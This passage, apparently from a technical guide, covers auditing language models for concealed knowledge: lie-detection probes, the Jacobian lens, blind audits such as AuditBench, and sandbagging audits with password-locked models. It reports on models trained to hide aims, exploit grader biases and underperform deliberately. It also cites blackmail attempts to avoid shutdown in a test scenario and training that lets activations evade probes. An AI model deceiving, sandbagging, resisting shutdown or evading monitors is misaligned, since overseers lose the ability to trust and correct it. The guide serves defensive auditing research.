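| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary text, and it no longer separated the two. An auditor with no confirmed lies from the model under investigation would have trouble setting a better one.

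The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues just instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender, the probe on the answer performed close to chance, so it couldn't handle this kind of lie even when the model hadn't been trained to hide the secret. The probe on "did you lie?" still scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to hide the secret weakened this probe.

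A language model that read the liars' chains of thought did best, at 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected an influential figure from the 2025 study, which had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. They found an error in the released code that set the threshold, and after correction the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

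Across 31 models of very different sizes, all the detectors tended to be better at spotting lies that models were instructed to tell when the models were more capable. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the same holds for lies a model learned in training.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe for falsehood may miss such statements.

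### Distinguishing hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

An auditor may want to know which answer the model recognises as correct, and not merely whether it is lying. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The method gives the model a question with several possible answers and records the activations at the end of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto averages the difference between the correct option and the others:

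w = average of (activations for the correct option − mean activations for the wrong options)

For a new question, the option whose activations point furthest along w is the one the model appears to recognise.

Eight models were told to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer. Guessing among four options gives 0.25. The method also identified 85% of the concealed answers when a model had been trained to underperform. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge, the result fell to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. The method therefore helps distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that doesn't know it.

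Calculating w requires someone to know which of the model's honest answers are correct, although Dingeto describes the method as needing no labelled collection of truths. A variant without labels exists, but it finds only a similar direction. A fall to the baseline doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, because light retraining can restore some of it.

The study also shows that a probe can score highly without detecting what the model believes. One simple probe reached 98.5% accuracy by reading what the model was about to output, and its accuracy dropped to chance in a test that separated the output from the belief.

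### Words a model is ready to say

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same code, which is roughly true only near the end of the model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer shifts the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer:

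J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W × J × h

The full formula also rescales J × h before the last multiplication. Without J, this is the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that the model is generally disposed to say when it has such activations, even if it doesn't say them this time. In one example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had noticed a bug in code it was reading.

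To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues altered them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the model's representation of various concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the activations. Swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. A model may therefore contain much information that it can't easily report. The readout may help distinguish influences that a model leaves out of its explanation from those it can't describe, because the model could probably have mentioned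 an influence that appears there.

The lens has also revealed things that models kept out of their answers. One planted-secret model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its training, and to conceal this aim. Even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words. They never appeared in a version without the planted aim, and they did not show up with the logit lens. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice these two among many harmless ones.

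In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The readout included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though it still refused to blackmail the executive in most runs.

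Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through these representations. A model can carry out well-practised behaviour without them, and a trained habit of refusing may need no reportable content. Unless researchers extend it, the lens reads only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment.

### What a probe may be tracking instead

The auditor could train a probe on the 600 programs the model did answer questions about, then apply it to the 400 it refused. But several different quantities could fit those 600 examples equally well. To separate them from the model's belief, the auditor needs cases in which they disagree with it:

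| What the probe may track | A case that would expose it |
|---|---|
| What the model is about to say | The model gives an answer it is known not to believe |
| What the text suggests | A comment calls a sound program unsafe |
| What the experts would say | The model has detected a flaw that the experts miss |

The auditor can create cases of the first two kinds by instructing the model to lie and by planting misleading comments. Researchers can create cases of the last kind by planting flaws, but not for questions whose answers nobody knows.

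The results of Mallen and colleagues are less reassuring here than they look, because their probes learned from correct answers to questions that Bob would often have got wrong. A probe that tracked Bob's opinion would therefore have done badly in training. The experiment shows that a probe can distinguish the right answer from the model's output, but it didn't test training only on examples the evaluator gets right, which is the case that matters for distinguishing the translator from the simulator.

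The auditor could also use the probe's reading as a shadow variable, as with the safety check, but the overall estimate will be wrong if the probe works less well on concealed answers. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the programs that the model admits are flawed and 10% of those it honestly calls sound. If the probe flags only 60% of the 300 flawed programs that the model refuses to discuss, the overall estimate falls from 40% to 29%. The drop in probe performance from instructed to trained liars suggests that current probes may have this weakness.

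### Narrowing the options

Two of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief, coherence and use, help rule out some of these alternatives. A coherent probe that gives a probability of 0.7 that program A is flawed should give at least 0.7 that A or B is flawed. It should also give the same answer when the auditor renames the variables or translates the program into another language. Such tests would expose a probe that has learned to detect "not" or to follow comments. They are less effective against a probe that tracks the experts' opinions, because those opinions may be just as consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that even full agreement with the rules of probability would rule out some alternatives but would not isolate truth.

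Interventions test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why this matters with the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts or use them when he buys shares. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that the model doesn't act on.

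Dingeto tested this by adding the recognition direction to the activations at a wrong option. One model, gemma-2-9b, then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that normally makes the model output the option's letter had no effect. The model therefore uses the recognition direction. But the intervention left its choice unchanged in four out of five cases, so other parts of the activations probably matter too.

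In the running example, the auditor could alter the representation that the probe reads while the model builds the refused programs into the larger application. Suppose the model normally adds the safety check to 80% of the programs that the probe marks as flawed. If shifting the representation towards "sound" lowers that rate to 20%, while random shifts of the same size leave it at 80%, the model seems to use this representation to decide how far to trust a program. If the probe had found only the model's estimate of the experts' opinion, the shift should have changed what the model tells the experts, but not whether it adds a check they will never see. The test can't distinguish these two explanations if the model expects experts to review the application, because it might then add the check to please them.

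These tests also assume that nobody has trained the model to defeat the probe. Dingeto cites work in which researchers optimised a model's activations until probes detected none of its harmful behaviour, although the behaviour continued. A developer could cause this by accident. If training penalises a model whenever a probe flags a lie, the model may learn to stop lying, or to represent its lies in a way the probe can't detect.

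## Checking an estimate when the true answer is unknown

The auditor estimates that the model's honest answer is yes to about 40% of the 1,000 questions. Asking the model to confirm this would only produce another answer of doubtful honesty, but the auditor can test the estimation method on cases where someone else knows the answer.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a secret and another team tries to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such an audit of a model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams discovered the aim. That is encouraging, but the audit covered only one model, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

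Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or withholding information from people who might harm animals. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or with chats that demonstrate it. They then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

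| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Document completion, starting the reply or writing as the user | 34.5–35.0% |
| Document completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
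| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent often used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered document completion without help, the agent never tried it. Shifting the activations towards honesty was counterproductive because the models then produced false confessions of faults, which the agent followed as leads. The success rates therefore depend on how well the agent used each tool as well as on the tool itself.

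How the researchers planted a behaviour also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

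In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of models with known planted behaviours and trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes any of these models state its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which had not been used to train it. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the real advantage may be small.

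Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 audit. Its answers disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but never the aim that connected them. An auditor could therefore find many of a system's behaviours and still miss the aim behind them.

These success rates also don't account for false positives. Every AuditBench model has a planted secret, and the agent isn't penalized for making nine wrong guesses. The benchmark measures how often an auditor finds a secret that exists, but auditors also need to know how often the same method would report a secret in a model that has none.

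### Abilities a system may be hiding

False accusations are a particular danger when a system may be hiding an ability, because poor performance usually just reflects low ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between showing an ability and having it. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not contain a French dictionary. To prove that a model lacks an ability, an auditor would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, so a test score is only a lower bound on ability.

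Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. On multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used, which is a problem if a system's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

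*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit that used such models. Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of the five unusual behaviours to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours investigating the models without being allowed to train them, then another 80 with training allowed. For comparison, they had a small model that they knew did not sandbag. The table gives the second team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

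| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on a computer security test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a disguised copy of the comparison model | 95% | 95% |

Before they could train the models, the investigators judged only Oak correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two underperforming models. It had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Extra layers that did nothing made Yew, the comparison model, look larger, so the investigators expected it to do better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. They may have exaggerated their confidence, because the rules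 required at least 90% confidence for each underperforming model.

The investigators based much of their first verdict on trying different prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looking for surprising improvements. Models that were not underperforming sometimes improved as much as those that were, and the investigators never found a principled way to tell the two apart.

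Training on one correct answer was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores on every test where Cedar had been underperforming, and the investigators changed their minds. It would also have raised Oak's score on the security test by about 35 percentage points, but the investigators ran out of time to try it. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so the size of an increase doesn't show how much a model was withholding. Baobab, which wasn't withholding anything, improved by 10 points on a science test, and this kept it under suspicion.

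Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tests themselves. This training requires correct answers, so it works for a security test with a known solution but not for determining whether a model privately considers a program flawed.

### Checks on the auditor's estimate

The auditor should first run the whole method on a control, a model without the suspected secret. For example, the prewritten opening changed 50 of the audited model's 500 "no" answers to "yes". If it also changes about a tenth of the "no" answers from a model with no stake in the programs, concealment isn't needed to explain the change.

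One control may not be enough. Taylor and colleagues found that different innocent models responded to different prompts, so comparing against only one was misleading. If no suitable control exists, the auditor can use control questions. Cooney and colleagues asked models that concealed the user's gender whether they also knew the user's age or hair colour. If a method also reports concealment on those questions, it is detecting something other than the secret.

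Controls can also show whether a planted secret is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. The researchers announced in advance that, to pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour more than half the time when a prompt called for it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the auditing method may not be at fault.

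Next, the auditor can hide some known answers and see whether the method recovers them. The auditor has to imitate the feared pattern, in which the model is more likely to withhold a yes than a no. Hiding answers at random would be too easy a test, because even a method that ignored the gaps would pass. Suppose that, of the 600 answered questions, the auditor hides 75 of the 100 yeses and 80 of the 500 noes. Ignoring the gaps would then give 25 yeses in 445 answers, or 5.6%, although the true share is 16.7%.

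The safety check does much better. The model added it to 80% of the programs it called flawed and 20% of those it called sound, so it appears in 60 + 16 = 76 of the 155 hidden cases. The earlier formula gives:

(76/155 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48

That is 75 yeses, the correct number. But the auditor chose what to hide by looking only at the answers, so the check met the second condition for a shadow variable automatically. The real danger is that whether the model stays silent also depends on the check. To imitate this, the auditor can hide the yeses without a check first. All 20 of them disappear, along with 55 of the 80 that have one. The check now appears in 71 of the 155 hidden cases and in all 25 remaining yeses:

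(71/155 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.32

The method now finds 50 yeses instead of 75. Repeating this with several patterns shows the auditor which ones would distort the estimate and by how much. However, the model gave all of these answers, and it may behave differently with the 400 it refused.

The auditor can then compare methods that fail for different reasons. Agreement is weak evidence if one cause could mislead them all. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, the software that read Baobab's answers and the probes that read its activations both raised suspicions because the model, though innocent, had strange habits. On Cedar, the probes correctly indicated deception on many tests while the answers looked harmless, but the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Investigating that disagreement further might have changed their verdict.

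In the running example, the safety check and the written opening both led to an estimate of 40%. The auditor can go further and predict how often they should agree on individual programs. If the model considers 300 of the 400 refused programs flawed, the check should appear in 80% of these and 20% of the other 100. The opening should draw a yes for all 300 and for a tenth of the others. If the two methods make unrelated errors, the number of programs with both signs should be:

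300 × 0.8 × 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 242

The check appeared in 260 of the 400 programs, and the opening drew 310 yeses. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in only about 260 × 310/400 = 202 programs. The auditor should write down the estimate's prediction of 242 before counting. A count near 242 would support the estimate, while one near 202 would prove that something in it is wrong. Even a count near 242 might arise because both signs depend on something else, such as how complicated a program looks.

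Predictions about how a model will behave when it hides knowledge can be wrong. On a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answers should score about as well as chance, while one that recognises the right answers and avoids them should score worse. A score well below chance would then reveal hidden knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this on small models told to underperform, and they didn't score below chance. One Llama model instead chose option E 21.1 percentage points more often, apparently regardless of which answer was right. An auditor looking only for below-chance scores would have missed the underperformance. Larger models may behave differently, and auditors would need to test on new models whether a shift between options reveals underperformance.

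*Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether a model is willing to underperform, which doesn't require knowing its full ability. The researchers give the model harmless data-analysis questions but describe them as a test of a dangerous ability. They tell the model that it has answered ten correctly, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will undergo a procedure that damages its capabilities. A deliberately wrong answer to the next question shows that the model will hide an ability when it has a reason to. A correct answer shows much less, because the model may not believe the threat.

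### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when concealment is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers conceal something, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 of the 100 answers that conceal something and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

The same detector's alarms are far more reliable when concealment is common. If 100 of the model's 500 "no" answers are false denials, the detector flags 90 of them and 20 of the 400 honest ones, so 82% of its alarms are right. An auditor can't interpret an alarm without some idea of how common concealment is among the answers examined.

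When concealment is rare, reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching extra cases. Cooney and colleagues corrected the probe's catch rate from 96% to 73.2%, with false alarms on 1% of harmless responses. If 1% of responses were deceptive, this correction would lower the share of alarms that were correct only from 49% to 43%. That share would be just 15% for the detector that catches 90% of deceptive responses but gives false alarms on 5% of harmless ones.

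A second detector can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same rates as the first and examines only the 585 flagged answers, it flags 81 of the concealed ones and about 25 of the honest ones, so 77% of the answers flagged by both detectors are concealed ones. If both detectors react to the same harmless habit, such as double negatives, the second adds little or nothing.

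Estimating the amount of concealment from the number of alarms is also unreliable when concealment is rare. The detector flagged 5.85% of the 10,000 answers. If its false-alarm rate were actually 5.85% instead of 5%, it would flag the same number with no concealment. An estimate of the false-alarm rate from 1,000 honest answers has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish 1% concealment from none.

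The adapter that makes models describe themselves is a weak alarm. It produced claims of underperformance in 33.0% of responses from the two underperforming models in Taylor and colleagues' audit, and in 15.8% of responses from other models with planted behaviours, which weren't underperforming. If an auditor thought a model had a 1% chance of underperforming, a single such claim should raise that to only about 2%. A high rate over many responses is stronger evidence, but two underperforming models are too few to show how much this rate varies between models.

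### From planted secrets to a system's own

All these tests use secrets that researchers chose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such secrets may be too easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. An aim that formed over a long period of training could be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues suspect that a password-locked ability is easier to recover than one that a system withholds for its own reasons, because such a system might resist attempts to recover it.

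In an experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, models with the adapter admitted a planted behaviour in 22 to 26% of responses when the researchers planted it after training the adapter. The rate fell to 8 to 10% when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. The second case is closer to a secret that a developer's own model already has, although the researchers planted that behaviour too. The adapter still helped in both cases, since neither model admitted its behaviour without it.

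Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector requires a model that believes one thing and says another, and that establishing what the model believes is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore use only models whose lies are detectable in at least some setting, which excludes the hardest cases. When Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing planted-secret models, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

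A model that researchers have trained to withhold something may also do so by reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what the other player will think. A model trained to give wrong answers without a password is probably more like the opossum. A detector that works on it might fail on a system that plans its deception, and there are no confirmed examples of such systems to test it on.

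Planted secrets can be harder to find, in one respect, than secrets a system develops itself. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to work out when or how to do it. A system that developed its own strategy might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could detect it.

Casademunt and colleagues drew many withheld facts out of censored Qwen3 models, which partly answers the objection that planted secrets are artificial. But the methods ranked differently on these models than on the secrets Cywiński and colleagues planted, and the censored models had no apparent goal that withholding the facts would serve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* recommends studying such natural cases, but warns that they have more possible explanations than planted ones and that current models may not deceive strategically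 in natural settings.

An auditor shouldn't assume that a success rate measured on planted secrets also holds for a system that may have formed its own. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell by more than half when researchers changed only how they planted and protected the same 14 behaviours. A secret that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find than any of these.

### What to report

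A reader of the auditor's report needs to know how much of the 40% comes from data and how much from assumptions. The report should state:

- **The quantity.** The 40% describes the model's honest answers, not how many programs are really flawed.
- **The data and the bounds.** These are the counts of yeses, noes and refusals, and the worst-case bounds with and without an allowance for false denials.
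- **The assumptions behind the estimate.** One is that the safety check meets the second condition for a shadow variable. The report should give the results if this is wrong by various amounts.
- **Everything the auditor tried.** This includes the access the auditor had, the methods that found nothing and the predictions written down in advance. Someone who tries 20 prompts and reports only the most suspicious reply has shown very little.
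- **The error rates.** The report should give the results on control models and deliberately hidden answers, the false-alarm rate, and the frequency of concealment that the auditor assumed.
- **The test cases.** It should describe the planted secrets on which researchers have tested the method and how they differ from the suspected one.

The wording of the conclusion should match the evidence. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible to use a lie detector as one of several auditing tools, but they consider it well out of reach to use one to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". An auditor who has found no sign of concealment should report that these methods found none and how often they detected concealment in the test cases.
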